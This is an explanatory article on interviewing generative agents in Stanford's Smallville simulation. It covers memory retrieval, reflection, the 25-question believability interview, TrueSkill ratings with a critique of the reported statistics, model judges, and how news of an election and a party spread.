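# Interviewing Generative Agents While Their Simulation Runs

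## How a generative agent stores experience and answers a question

Generative agents are software characters whose words and actions are written by a large language model, a program that takes a text and produces a plausible continuation of it. They differ from an ordinary chatbot playing a part because the software records each character's experience and draws on that record every time the character acts or speaks. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Generative Agents* with a working example called Smallville, a simulated town in the style of the video game The Sims, where 25 characters got up, went to work, talked and made plans over two days of game time. The characters ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. Park and colleagues describe them with verbs such as "remember" and "decide", but warn that these are shorthand and imply no genuine agency.

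A simulated society like Smallville has no winning condition, so its developers can't measure progress by wins and losses, as they could with a program that plays StarCraft. It produces only a growing log of statements such as "Isabella Rodriguez is checking her emails". Researchers who want to know whether news of an election has spread through the town can search that log for conversations about it. But a logged conversation doesn't show whether the agent who took part can still recall the news when it matters, so researchers ask the agent.

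An interview probe, or probe, is a fixed question that a researcher uses to measure an agent's state, not to move the simulation forward. Because the wording stays the same, the researcher can compare answers from 25 agents, from one agent on different days, or from two runs (complete executions of the simulation) that unfolded quite differently.

Whether a question is a probe depends on its purpose, because the same channel has other uses. Smallville's users typed to the agents in plain English under a persona of their choice. One user, posing as a reporter, asked who was running for office, a question that could serve as a measurement. The shopkeeper John Lin replied that he and his friends had agreed to vote for Sam Moore. Users could also change the story by speaking as an agent's "inner voice". When that voice told John to run against Sam, he entered the race and told his wife and son.

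"Who is running for mayor?" is a convenient question to trace through the system, because only Sam's memory contained the answer when the Smallville simulation started.

### The memory stream

Every agent has a memory stream, a time-stamped, plain-language list of everything the agent has observed, planned and concluded. The stream begins with seed memories. The researchers wrote a paragraph about each character, and the software split it at the semicolons and stored each piece as a separate memory. One of John's seed memories is that he and his colleague Tom Moreno like to discuss local politics.

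From then on, the game server sends an agent whatever lies within its visual range at each time step, and these observations go into the stream. Many are trivial ("The refrigerator is empty"). Others record conversations, which is how news of the election spreads. When Sam tells Tom at the grocery store that he is running, Tom's stream gains an entry recording it.

Each entry holds a description, the time it was created and the time it was last accessed. It also has an importance score, which is set once, when the entry is created. The software prompts the language model to rate the event's likely poignancy from 1 (purely mundane, such as brushing teeth) to 10 (extremely poignant, such as a break-up or a college acceptance). The model gave "cleaning up the room" a 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" an 8. If the model gives Sam's announcement a low score, the agent is less likely to retrieve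 that memory whenever someone asks about the election.

### Which memories reach the model

The language model does not see the whole stream when it answers. In 2023 the stream did not fit into the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and Park and colleagues add that a full stream can distract the model even when it fits. They also tried summarising everything, but Isabella, who works at the town's cafe, then gave a bland answer about event collaborations and cleanliness when asked what she was passionate about. With a selection of relevant memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

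Retrieval is the step that makes this selection. It scores every memory in the stream against the current situation, or in an interview against the question:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency decays exponentially, as 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory, so a memory the agent retrieves often keeps a high score even if the event is old. Importance is the stored rating from 1 to 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the question and the memory. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the similarity is high when the two texts are about similar things.

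These quantities have different scales, so the software converts each to a range of 0 to 1 by min-max scaling: it subtracts the lowest value among the memories and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. All three weights (the alphas) equal 1 in the published description. The software then ranks the memories by total score and puts as many of the top ones into the prompt as will fit.

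Rescaling gives recency much more influence over which memories are retrieved. At 0.995 per hour, a memory takes about 138 game hours to lose half its raw recency, and over a two-day run it never drops below 0.78. Raw recency would therefore hardly separate one memory from another. After rescaling, the stalest memory gets 0 and the freshest gets 1.

Suppose the stream held only the three memories below when the agent received the question about the mayor. The importance ratings of the room and the date are published. The other inputs are invented for illustration: an importance rating of 5 for Sam's announcement, and raw similarities of 0.85 for the announcement, 0.65 for the date and 0.60 for the room.

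| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency, scaled | Importance, scaled | Relevance, scaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a crush out on a date | 10 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| Sam says he is running for mayor | 30 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Cleaning up the room | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The date ranks above the one memory that answers the question. This does no harm with three memories, because all of them fit into the prompt. When there are hundreds and only some fit, a relevant memory that is old and only moderately important can be left out.

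The rule also always returns memories, even when none of them answers the question. Relevance is scaled relative to whatever the stream contains, so if an agent that has never heard of an election is asked about one, some memory still gets a relevance of 1. The language model has to detect that none of the retrieved memories answers the question.

Sources disagree about how many later systems use this exact rule. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on memory for scientific work, claims that most retrieval-based memories still do, and describes the scheme with the same equal weights. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) instead calls retrieval by similarity alone the dominant approach and treats the combined score as an alternative. Social simulations do follow the general pattern. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), for instance,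 agents store observations with a model-estimated importance and retrieve a small weighted selection.

Off-the-shelf components vary in how they score memories, though. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a toolkit for agent simulations, keeps the factor of 0.995 but counts simulation steps instead of hours, and has no relevance term yet. The formula in LangChain's *Time-Weighted Retriever*, a component for building language-model applications, adds recency to relevance and leaves out importance. An agent without a relevance term would answer the question about the mayor from whichever memories were recent or important, even if they were unrelated to the mayor. Two studies can therefore ask "generative agents" the same questions but test rather different rules for selecting memories.

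### Reflection and planning

Besides observations, the stream contains reflections, which are general conclusions that the agent draws from several memories and stores as new memories. The software adds up the importance scores of the latest events an agent has perceived and starts a round of reflection when the sum passes 150. In Smallville this happened roughly two or three times a day.

To begin a round of reflection, the software gives the language model the 100 most recent records and prompts it for the three most salient high-level questions they could answer, such as what topic the student Klaus Mueller is passionate about. The software uses each question as a query to retrieve memories, and the model infers a few insights from them, citing the records behind each one. The software adds these insights, such as "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification", to the stream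 with pointers to the cited records. Later rounds can draw on earlier reflections, so the conclusions form a tree with observations at the bottom and more abstract statements higher up.

Reflections change an agent's answers. Klaus was asked to pick one acquaintance to spend an hour with. He chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he met often but only in passing, when his memory stream held only observations, but chose Maria, who shares his interest in research, when it also held reflections.

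The stream also holds plans. Each day the model drafts an agenda of five to eight broad chunks from the agent's summary description and an account of the previous day. It splits these into hours, then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. If the agent reacts to something unexpected, the model rewrites the plan from that moment onward. Park and colleagues found that without a plan, the model would have Klaus eat lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1.

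Retrieval ranks observations, reflections and plans together, so an agent's answer about the election may rest on a conversation it took part in, a conclusion the model generated from several conversations, or a plan to discuss the election with a neighbour. An interviewer may not be able to tell which from the wording of the answer.

### From memories to an answer

Besides retrieved memories, the model receives a short summary of the agent, which many of Smallville's prompts include. The summary gives the agent's name, age and traits, followed by three passages on the agent's core characteristics, current daily occupation and feeling about recent progress in life. The software builds these passages from retrieved memories. It refreshes the summary only at intervals, so the summary can lag behind events.

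Park and colleagues do not print their interview prompt, but it is probably close to their prompt for conversations between agents. That prompt contains the agent's summary, the date and time, the agent's current activity and latest observation, a digest of relevant memories, and the dialogue so far. It ends with the question of how the agent would respond. In a simplified account in lecture slides from a Stanford course, the question serves as the query, retrieval selects memories from the stream, and the model produces the output.

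In the last step, the model writes a reply in the character's voice. When asked who was running in the election, Klaus replied, "I've heard that Sam Moore is considering running for local mayor."

### What a wrong answer leaves open

Klaus's answer required an event to put the candidacy into his memory stream, retrieval to rank that entry high enough, and the model to use it. A correct answer is decent evidence that every step worked, provided the model could not have guessed it, but a wrong answer is much less informative because it does not show which step failed.

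Two other residents of Smallville illustrate the problem. Rajiv Patel had heard of Sam's candidacy, but when asked about the election he said, "I haven't been following the election too closely." His memory stream contained the information, and Park and colleagues count the case as a failure of retrieval. Isabella correctly confirmed that Sam was running, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Evidently the relevant memory was retrieved and the model added an invented detail. The researchers needed the record to diagnose both errors.

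Research on AI assistants, whose memory has a similar structure, supports this. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the work into writing facts down, managing the store and reading from it. They argue that researchers cannot tell from external behaviour which stage caused a wrong answer, and that the usual single accuracy figure combines errors from different stages. To find the cause, researchers have to inspect the system's internals or test its parts separately.

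One way to do so is to check the stages in order. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a graph-based memory system, first checks whether the necessary memory is missing from the store or unusable, then whether the ranking left it out. It attributes the failure to the answering step only if all the necessary documents were among the top ten. Even that last category can include different kinds of error, such as faulty date arithmetic or a mistake in grading the answer.

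*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) compares a model's accuracy under three conditions: in normal operation, with the stored material but no retrieval step, and with the raw history. The gain from bypassing retrieval measures the accuracy lost in retrieval. The further gain from using the raw history measures the accuracy lost when the system built its store, and any remaining errors come from how the model reads the material. Across 48 histories, retrieval accounted for only 6% of the lost accuracy when the system kept notes, but 81% when it searched its material for relevant passages at the time of the question. Smallville's stream looks more like the second arrangement, since it keeps nearly everything and relies on ranking, so retrieval is a likely source of error there. This is an inference from the design, because Park and colleagues did not run this comparison.

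Asking the model to find its own mistake seems a poor substitute. *MemDoctor* (2026) tested this on 247 wrong answers whose cause the researchers knew. Before any feedback, the model classified a third of them as correct. After being told that the answers were wrong, it mostly attributed the errors to the answering step (about 60% of diagnoses in the second to fourth rounds). Memory writing became its most frequent diagnosis only in the fifth round.

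All these methods depend on knowing the right answer and, usually, which memory contains it. That is feasible for a planted fact such as Sam's candidacy, but no single memory contains the answer to a question like whom Klaus would most enjoy spending an hour with.

### Four choices for the interviewer

Interviewing agents before a run establishes a baseline, so researchers can distinguish what they wrote into the characters from what the characters picked up later. Interviews after a run cannot disturb it, but they capture only the final state. Interviews during a run can follow a change as it happens, but they risk influencing it. Park and colleagues interviewed agents at the start and end of their two game days and did not pause the simulation midway for questions. They do not say when they held an additional set of interviews with seven agents who had missed a party. *Computational Agents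 Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an account from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), also describes the researchers interviewing the agents after two days of interaction.

The interviewer also has to choose between questioning the agent in character, as was done with Stanford's agents, and giving a language model the agent's memories and asking it, from outside, what the agent knows. An answer in character is closer to what the agent might tell a neighbour, which is useful if the study is about conversation, but it also reflects the character's manner and the model's habits. Park and colleagues suspected that the model's training to follow instructions made the agents too agreeable. Isabella rarely refused other agents' ideas for her party, and when asked later whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested, though it had not been among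 her interests. A model answering from outside avoids some of this role-play. It may also find connections in the memories that the agent would never have retrieved.

A read-only probe changes nothing that the agent will later use, while a stored probe adds the question or the answer to the agent's memory, where it can come up again in plans and conversations. Deleting the text is not enough to make a probe read-only under Stanford's rule, because retrieving a memory to answer the question also resets that memory's recency.

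The last choice is how to score the answer. Human judges can rate how believable it is, or a record check can compare it with the memory stream or event log to see whether it is true of the run. Researchers can also compare it with the agent's earlier answers or later actions. The Stanford study used believability ratings for a 25-question interview and record checks for claims to have heard particular news. The two methods can give different results for the same answer. For example, Rajiv, a busy painter, said he hadn't been following the election too closely, which is believable, but his memory stream shows that he had heard who was running.

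## Stanford's 25-question interview and how its answers were ranked

Park and colleagues used their longest interview to find out which components of the agent mattered. At the end of a two-day run in Smallville, they put the same questions to the full agent and to several ablations, which are versions with one or more components switched off. They then asked 100 people to rank the answers by believability, which is roughly how convincing a person finds an answer as coming from that character. Believability had long been a central aim of research on game characters, which should give an illusion of life and seem to act of their own accord, as Disney's animated characters do.

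### The questions

The interview has five questions in each of five areas. Park and colleagues published the full list with sample answers from Klaus Mueller, the sociology student. In shortened form, the questions are:

| Area | Questions to the agent |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Introduce yourself. What is your occupation? What is your interest? Who do you live with? What is your typical weekday like? |
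| Memory | Who is [name]? Who is Kane Martinez? Who is running for the election? Was there a Valentine's Day party? Who is [another name]? |
| Plans | What will you be doing at 6 am today? At 6 pm? At 10 pm? What will you have just finished doing at 12 pm? At 1 pm? |
| Reactions | What would you do if your breakfast were burning? If the bathroom were occupied? If you had to cook but the refrigerator were empty? If you saw a friend walking by? If you saw fire on the street? |
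| Reflections | What inspires you most right now? What book would [name] like? What would you get her for her birthday? How would you compliment her? Which person you talked to recently would you spend time with? |

The names in brackets vary by agent. For the memory questions, the researchers chose them at random from the residents the agent had interacted with, and for the reflection questions they chose those it had interacted with most.

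About nine of the 25 questions concern relationships. When asked who Wolfgang Schulz was, Klaus replied that he had met Wolfgang recently, and that Wolfgang had helped with his paper on gentrification, given him resources and invited him to lunch. A researcher could check each of those claims against the memory stream. The questions about books and birthdays are harder, because the agent has to infer someone's taste from what it knows about them. Klaus drew on Ayesha Khan's thesis on Shakespeare's language to suggest a work of literary criticism or a collection of the poetry. For her birthday he suggested only "something that reflects our shared interests, like a book".

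These questions cover only one side of a relationship. Ayesha gets no matching question, so the interview can't show whether she would describe the friendship the same way. Some answers also have no fixed truth to check them against. Klaus named Ayesha as the person he would like to spend time with, although he had picked Maria in the researchers' illustration of reflection. Both choices are believable, and no log entry could prove either wrong.

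Every agent gets the same question about Kane Martinez, including some who have never met him. For those agents, the question tests whether the model invents an acquaintance. Klaus said he wasn't sure who Kane was and asked to hear more.

Other questions reveal part of the answer. The election question presupposes an election, and an agent could say yes to the party question without remembering anything, though Klaus named both Isabella and the cafe. The plan questions use the future tense for hours "today" starting at 6 am, but the agents came from the end of the second day. Park and colleagues do not give the time on the agents' clock, but if it was evening, most of those hours had passed, and an agent could have answered from its memory of the day instead of its plan.

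Anyone repeating the interview also has to choose between two versions of the wording. The main text of the Stanford paper gives "Who is running for mayor?" and "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" as examples. In the full list, the mayor question is about "the election", and all the plan questions are about today.

### The five versions and the judges

Four versions of the software answered every question independently. The full agent could use observations, plans and reflections. One ablation could not use reflections, a second could not use reflections or plans, and a third had no access to the memory stream. Park and colleagues treat the third as representing earlier agents built on language models.

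For the fifth set of answers, the researchers recruited a different crowdworker, someone who does small paid tasks online, for each of the 25 agents. The worker watched a replay of the agent's two days, inspected its memory stream and answered in its voice. The first author then checked whether each worker's description of a typical weekday was coherent and in character. Four workers failed this check, and the researchers had others redo their answers.

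The 100 judges were recruited through Prolific, a platform for finding study participants, and were paid $15 an hour. All were adults in the United States who spoke fluent English. Seventy-three were men, and the median judge was between 25 and 34 years old. Each judge watched a replay of one randomly chosen agent's life and could look up everything in its memory stream. The judge then saw one randomly chosen question from each area, with the answers from all five versions of the agent, and ranked the versions from most to least believable. Because every judge ranked all five versions, which is called a within-subjects design, no version could rank lower just because it was assigned harsher judges.

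The session took about 30 minutes, during which a judge had to learn about two days of a character's life and read 25 answers. That left little time to search the memory stream to verify details. There are 625 combinations of agent and question, and 100 judges with five questions each could cover at most 500 of them. The results therefore describe the versions in general and can't establish how believable any particular answer was. Park and colleagues also do not publish separate scores for the five areas.

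### From rankings to ratings

A ranking shows the order of the versions but not the distance between them. To estimate the distances, Park and colleagues used TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live. It extends chess's Elo system to games with more than two players. In effect, they treated each judge's ranking as the result of one game, with the five versions as the players.

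*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the model behind the rating system. Each player has an underlying skill, which the system estimates as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A player's performance in any one game varies around that skill with standard deviation $\beta$, and the player with the higher performance wins. In the Stanford study, $\beta$ would cover everything that makes a version's answers look better to one judge than to another, such as the choice of agent and question and the judge's taste.

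Every player conventionally starts with $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 25/3$, as in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025). When player $i$ beats player $j$, the system raises the winner's mean:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c}\, v\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{c}\right), \qquad c=\sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

The function $v$ is large when the result is surprising and small when the ratings predicted it. The loser's mean falls by the corresponding rule, and both values of $\sigma$ shrink because the system has more information. With the usual default of $\beta = 25/6$, one game between two new players moves the winner's mean to about 29.2 and the loser's to about 20.8, and reduces each $\sigma$ from 8.3 to 7.2.

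The same model turns a gap between two ratings into a probability of winning. The difference between two performances follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_i-\mu_j$ and standard deviation $c$, so

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the full agent against the version without access to the memory stream, the gap is 8.68 and the denominator 5.98. The ratio is 1.45, which corresponds to a probability of 93%.

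| Version | Mean rating $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Chance that the full agent ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 | 0.72 | – |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
| No access to the memory stream | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

The ratings in the table are the published ones. The percentages are calculated from them, assuming the default $\beta$ because Park and colleagues do not report which value they used. If $\beta$ were twice as large, the same ratings would give 77% instead of 93%, and 60% instead of 69%.

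Even at the default, 69% is a fairly modest advantage, since about three in ten judges would rank the version without reflections above the full agent. The benefit of having some memory is much clearer than that of reflecting on it.

### How strong the evidence is

Park and colleagues checked the differences with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which assesses whether the ranks of several groups differ more than expected by chance, and found H(4) = 150.29, p < 0.001. They then ran Dunn tests on each pair of versions, adjusting for the number of comparisons. Every pair differed at p < 0.001 except the two lowest-rated, the crowdworkers and the version without memory.

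The Kruskal-Wallis test assumes that the groups are independent, but these are not, because a judge who puts one version first has to place the others lower. The Friedman test, which works on the rankings within each judge, is the usual choice for such data. If the data consist of 100 complete rankings without ties, the published H corresponds to a Friedman statistic of about 120, and anything above 18.5 would give p < 0.001. Using the wrong test therefore doesn't threaten the overall finding.

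One of the pairwise results is harder to reconcile with the ratings. The two middle ablations are 1.24 points apart and differ significantly, while the crowdworkers and the version without memory are 1.74 points apart and do not differ significantly. Dunn's test compares average ranks, and with 100 ranks in every group, the margin of error is the same for each pair, so a larger difference in average rank should always be more significant. TrueSkill ratings are not a simple rescaling of average ranks and can depend on the order in which results are processed, which may explain the mismatch. Without the raw rankings to confirm this, the evidence that plans help is weaker than the p-value suggests.

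The most misleading number is the effect size. Park and colleagues report Cohen's d = 8.16 between the full agent and the version without memory, "or eight standard deviations". Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the individual observations. In medicine or psychology, a d of 0.8 already counts as large, and a value of 8 would mean that the two sets of judgements almost never overlapped.

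The standard deviation in this calculation is TrueSkill's $\sigma$, which is the system's uncertainty about a rating, as *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Team-based Battle Royale Games* (2021) explains. It does not measure the spread of judgements. *GROOT* (2023), a paper on agents that play Minecraft, uses $\sigma$ appropriately, to place a player's real skill within two $\sigma$ of the mean with 95% confidence. By this method, the full agent's rating lies between about 28.5 and 31.3, and the rating of the version without reflections between about 25.5 and 28.3. This is good evidence that the full agent's rating is higher, but it doesn't show how often judges preferred that agent.

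Dividing a rating gap by $\sigma$ makes the effect look larger as the system becomes more certain of the ratings. In the game between two new players, the ratings are 8.4 points apart after one result and each $\sigma$ is 7.2, so the division gives 1.2. The Stanford ratings are about as far apart, at 8.7 points, but each $\sigma$ is about 0.7 after 100 judges, so the division gives 12. With more judges the result would keep growing, even if people's preferences stayed the same.

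The published d of 8.16 also doesn't match the usual formula, which gives about 12.2 when the two published $\sigma$ values are pooled. Dividing the difference in means by the square root of the sum of the squared $\sigma$ values gives 8.6, which is closer but still not equal.

Two other measures express the size of the difference better than d does. Dividing the gap by the default $\beta$, which does represent variation from one judgement to the next, gives about 2.1, which is still a large effect. Kendall's W runs from 0, when rankings show no common pattern, to 1, when all judges give the same order. If we again assume 100 complete rankings, the published H implies a W of about 0.3. Some of the disagreement must come from judges seeing different agents and questions, but a W of 0.3 is far from the near-unanimity that a d of 8 suggests.

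### What the comparison holds constant

All four versions of the software answered from memories that the full agent had gathered over the two simulated days. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate simulations would have drifted into different states, and the answers would have been about different events. They argue that this makes their results conservative, since an ablated agent would in reality have followed a different path from the full one.

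That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The design measures only how much reflections and plans help while an agent is answering. An agent without reflections still had access to conversations that the full agent held partly because of its reflections, so every version that can read observations keeps some of the benefit of reflections. The design can't show how an agent without reflections would have behaved, whom it would have met, or what it could have talked about at the end.

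The researchers also removed the components in a fixed order, so they did not test, for instance, a version with reflections but without plans. The 3.01-point drop after removing reflections and the further 1.24-point drop after removing plans may partly depend on that order, particularly because reflections can summarise what the plans contain.

The reaction questions reveal little about memory. A language model with no stored experience can reply that it would turn off the stove if breakfast were burning, and Park and colleagues describe these questions as a baseline of believable behaviour. Klaus's answer about the burning breakfast would suit any resident of the town, but his answer about an empty refrigerator began with cleaning the kitchen because the sink was full of dirty dishes, which the question hadn't mentioned. If the versions performed about equally on this fifth of the interview,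 the differences on the memory and reflection questions must have been larger than the overall ratings suggest. Separate scores for the five areas would show whether they were.

The sample is also narrow, because the 100 judges ranked answers from only 25 characters in one simulated town. The significance tests show that other judges would probably prefer the same versions, but reflections could help more or less in a second run with different events.

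The human baseline should also be read with caution. Stanford HAI reported that crowdworkers found the agents' answers more believable than those of humans pretending to be the agents. This is accurate, but the humans were playing a stranger whose life they had just watched on a replay, and only one of their 25 answers went through a quality check. The version of the agents without access to any memories did about as well as these humans. Park and colleagues say they wanted a basic level of competence for comparison, and that the baseline does not represent what expert humans could achieve.

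*InterviewPlayground* (2026), a simulation for testing AI interviewers, made a more demanding comparison, with people who answered as themselves. It paired human and simulated studies that used the same AI interviewer on the same topic, and compared how the interviewees rated the experience. The simulated and human ratings had moderately strong correlations, 0.60 for comfort and 0.67 for the overall experience, but the simulation underpredicted both ratings.

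### Errors that can still be believable

The Stanford study's first author also read the answers and sorted them by theme. Memory clearly helped. The animator Abigail Chen denied knowing Rajiv Patel when she had no access to her observations, but described his enthusiasm for poetry and artwork when she did. Reflection helped with questions that required combining several memories. Without it, Maria said she didn't know what Wolfgang would like for his birthday, even though they had talked many times, but with it she suggested books or software for composing music, because he was interested in mathematical composition.

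The full agent also made mistakes, some of which came from retrieval, like Rajiv's answer about the election. More strangely, Tom Moreno wasn't sure there was a Valentine's Day party but remembered that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at it. The software had retrieved his plan for the party but not his memory of hearing about it.

Other mistakes were embellishments, details that the model added to an otherwise correct memory. For example, Isabella claimed that Sam would make an announcement the next day, and Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had "authored Wealth of Nations". The language model took that detail from the biography of the eighteenth-century author with the same name. Park and colleagues report that agents rarely made up an experience from nothing and often admitted when they couldn't remember, but this is based on one person's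 reading, and they don't give a count of such cases for the interview.

Some of these errors would hurt an agent's believability ranking more than others. A judge who knows the name Adam Smith will notice that mistake immediately. Tom's confusion is also easy to spot, although everything he said about his own memory was honest. Isabella's invented announcement is much harder to catch, because candidates do make announcements and a judge would have to search the memory stream to find that the two had never discussed one. An embellished answer may rank above a plain, correct one because the extra detail makes the speaker sound better informed. The judges had access to the records, but their task was to rank believability, and Park and colleagues do not report how often the judges looked anything up or whether they penalised false details.

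Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?*, gave language models long profiles of television characters and asked them multiple-choice questions in character. Every question included the option that there was not enough information to answer. When the profile didn't contain the answer, that option was the correct one, and an invented answer was marked wrong. On questions about relationships, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the profile contained the answer and only 6% of the time when it didn't. GPT-3.5, from the model family behind Smallville, scored 91% and 31%. The scores suggest that only about 16 of the relationship questions were unanswerable, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is very large and most of the ten models showed it in every category of question.

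When GPT-3.5 played Homer Simpson, for example, it said that he was a Christian, which his profile did not mention. Xiao and colleagues count this as an error, even though many viewers of *The Simpsons* would find it believable, because the model should have relied on the profile it received. The models in this test answered from a fixed text, not from a memory stream that grows during a simulation, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are now old. The scoring method would still transfer easily to Smallville, where the Kane Martinez question already works this way for agents who have never met him.

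### Replacing the human judges with a model

Human judges are slow and expensive, so later studies of simulated towns have often used a language model instead. No published study appears to have had a model rank answers to these 25 questions and then measured how closely its rankings matched people's, though some have done part of this.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reused the Stanford questions in *Affordable Generative Agents* to test a cheaper version of the Stanford agent, one that reuses earlier plans and compresses what it knows about each acquaintance. In a town of 25 agents, this version used about 43% as many tokens as the original (tokens are the units of text that determine the cost of running a model). The team interviewed the new agents without the human ranking and concluded from the answers that the savings had done no harm. GPT-4 rated the agents' activities and conversations,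 but not their interview answers, for human-likeness on a five-point scale. The cheaper agents scored 3.21 for activities and 4.01 for dialogue, against 3.13 and 3.97 for the original design. Yu and colleagues support the reliability of these ratings by citing earlier work in which a model performed comparably to expert evaluators.

Their interview shows why answers need to be checked against the simulation's records. They write that their Klaus "correctly describes" other agents, including Kane Martinez, whom Stanford's Klaus did not know. The two may have met in the new run, or the model may have made up a plausible neighbour. A judge who sees only the answer, whether a person or GPT-4, can't tell which happened.

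The best agreement figures come from *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which added lasting emotions to a Stanford-style town of 25 agents. The researchers had three models from different companies rate the conversations, because models can favour text that resembles their own. The models used several scales, including believability from 0 to 10. Human annotators also rated conversations, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement between people and the model judge was 0.825 across all the scales combined.

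That is strong agreement, and it makes a model a reasonable substitute for people in rating conversations, although a pooled figure doesn't show the level of agreement on believability in particular. The agreement also may not carry over to the Stanford interview, where the judge has to compare five answers to one question, often with small differences between them, and may need to know two days of the character's history.

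Low agreement with individual crowdworkers would not necessarily mean that a model is a poor judge either. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used 468 Prolific workers for a different task, rating the replies of AI assistants. The model o3 agreed with the average human rating at an alpha of 0.583, while a single worker agreed with the average of the other workers at only 0.320. A fair test of a model judge on the 25 questions would therefore need several people to rank the same set of answers, which rarely happened in the Stanford study.

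Models can also do narrower jobs than judging believability. Hong and He (2025), in *Enhancing memory retrieval in generative agents through LLM-trained cross attention networks*, had a language model score the memories that an agent retrieved for its current situation, then used the scores to train a better retrieval step. In an interview, such scores could show that Rajiv's memory of the election never reached the model. *PICon* (2026) uses models to question persona agents over many turns and check their claims for consistency. Its best model for extracting claims from interview transcripts had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.73 against human annotations, so about a quarter of the claims that people identified were never checked. An agent could also pass by repeating the same invention. If Isabella always said that Sam would make an announcement tomorrow, only the memory stream would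 show that he had never told her so.

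## Stanford's yes-or-no questions about news, acquaintances and a party

The 25-question interview examined agents one at a time. To find out what had changed in the town as a whole over the two simulated days, Park and colleagues also asked all 25 agents some much simpler questions and scored each answer as yes or no. The totals showed how many agents had heard a piece of news and how many knew each other. The researchers could then compare what the agents knew with whether they turned up at a party.

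### The questions and the record check

When the run began, only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella Rodriguez knew about the Valentine's Day party she planned to hold at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 pm. At the end of the two days, the researchers asked every agent "Do you know who is running for mayor?" and "Did you know there is a Valentine's Day party?" They labelled an answer "yes" if it showed that the agent knew the news. Tamara Taylor wasn't sure who was running and hadn't known about the party, so she got two "no" labels. Klaus Mueller named Sam and said that Isabella had invited him to the party, so he got two "yes" labels.

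As in the longer interview, an agent could say yes to the party question without remembering anything. To guard against this, the researchers searched the agent's memory stream for the dialogue in which it had learned the news, and they did so for each "yes". They found one every time, so no agent had hallucinated, or claimed to know something its memory didn't support. Tracing the answers back to conversations also let them draw the path the invitation took from Isabella through the town.

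The labels don't cover details, though. Isabella had heard about Sam's candidacy, so her answer would pass this check even though she invented the announcement.

### How far the news spread

The number of agents who knew about Sam's candidacy rose from one to eight, and the number who knew about the party rose from one to 13. The Stanford paper gives 12 for the party because it counts only the agents who heard about it from someone else. The figure of 13, which later papers quote, also includes Isabella, the one agent who knew at the start.

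Both figures come from a single run. When Yu and colleagues ran their cheaper version of the agents several times, between 4 and 12 agents knew about the candidacy and between 12 and 17 knew about the party. The figure of eight for the candidacy could therefore easily have been 4 or 12. News of the party probably does spread further than news of the candidacy, which makes sense because Isabella works in a cafe and invites customers when she sees them.

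Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Infected Smallville*, reran the town on the newer model GPT-4.1-mini to study how news of a swine flu outbreak affects social life. In the three runs without that news, 12 or 13 agents knew about the party just before it began.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) tried to reproduce the result without simulating the town. It used a DeepSeek model's decisions to estimate how likely agents were to pass on the invitation and to attend, then calculated the spread over an assumed acquaintance network of 25 agents. The number who heard about the party depended heavily on who knew whom. The invitation reached about 7 agents when each had four acquaintances, 11.4 with about six, and about 19 with ten. When every informed agent could talk to everyone, it reached all 25.

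| Source | Method | Knew about the party | Came to the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Interviews with record check, one run | 13 | 5 |
| Yu and colleagues | Several runs with cheaper agents | 12–17 | Not reported |
| Choi and colleagues | Inspection of memories, three runs without flu news | 12–13 | 6–8 |
| *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* | Calculated spread, about six acquaintances each | 11.4 | 4.5 |

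These figures don't show that news spreads through Smallville as it would through a human town. The review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) found that 8 of 29 papers on generative simulations, including the Stanford study, validated some form of spread through a network. Such validation often means comparing the simulation with human behaviour, but Park and colleagues call their measurements descriptive and had no human town to compare them with.

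### What a "no" can hide

The researchers checked answers only when agents claimed to know something. Some of the 17 agents labelled "no" on the candidacy may have had the news in memory but failed to retrieve it. This happened in the longer interview to Rajiv Patel when he was asked about the election and to Tom Moreno when he was asked about the party. If Rajiv gave the same answer in this survey, at least nine agents had the news in memory, not eight.

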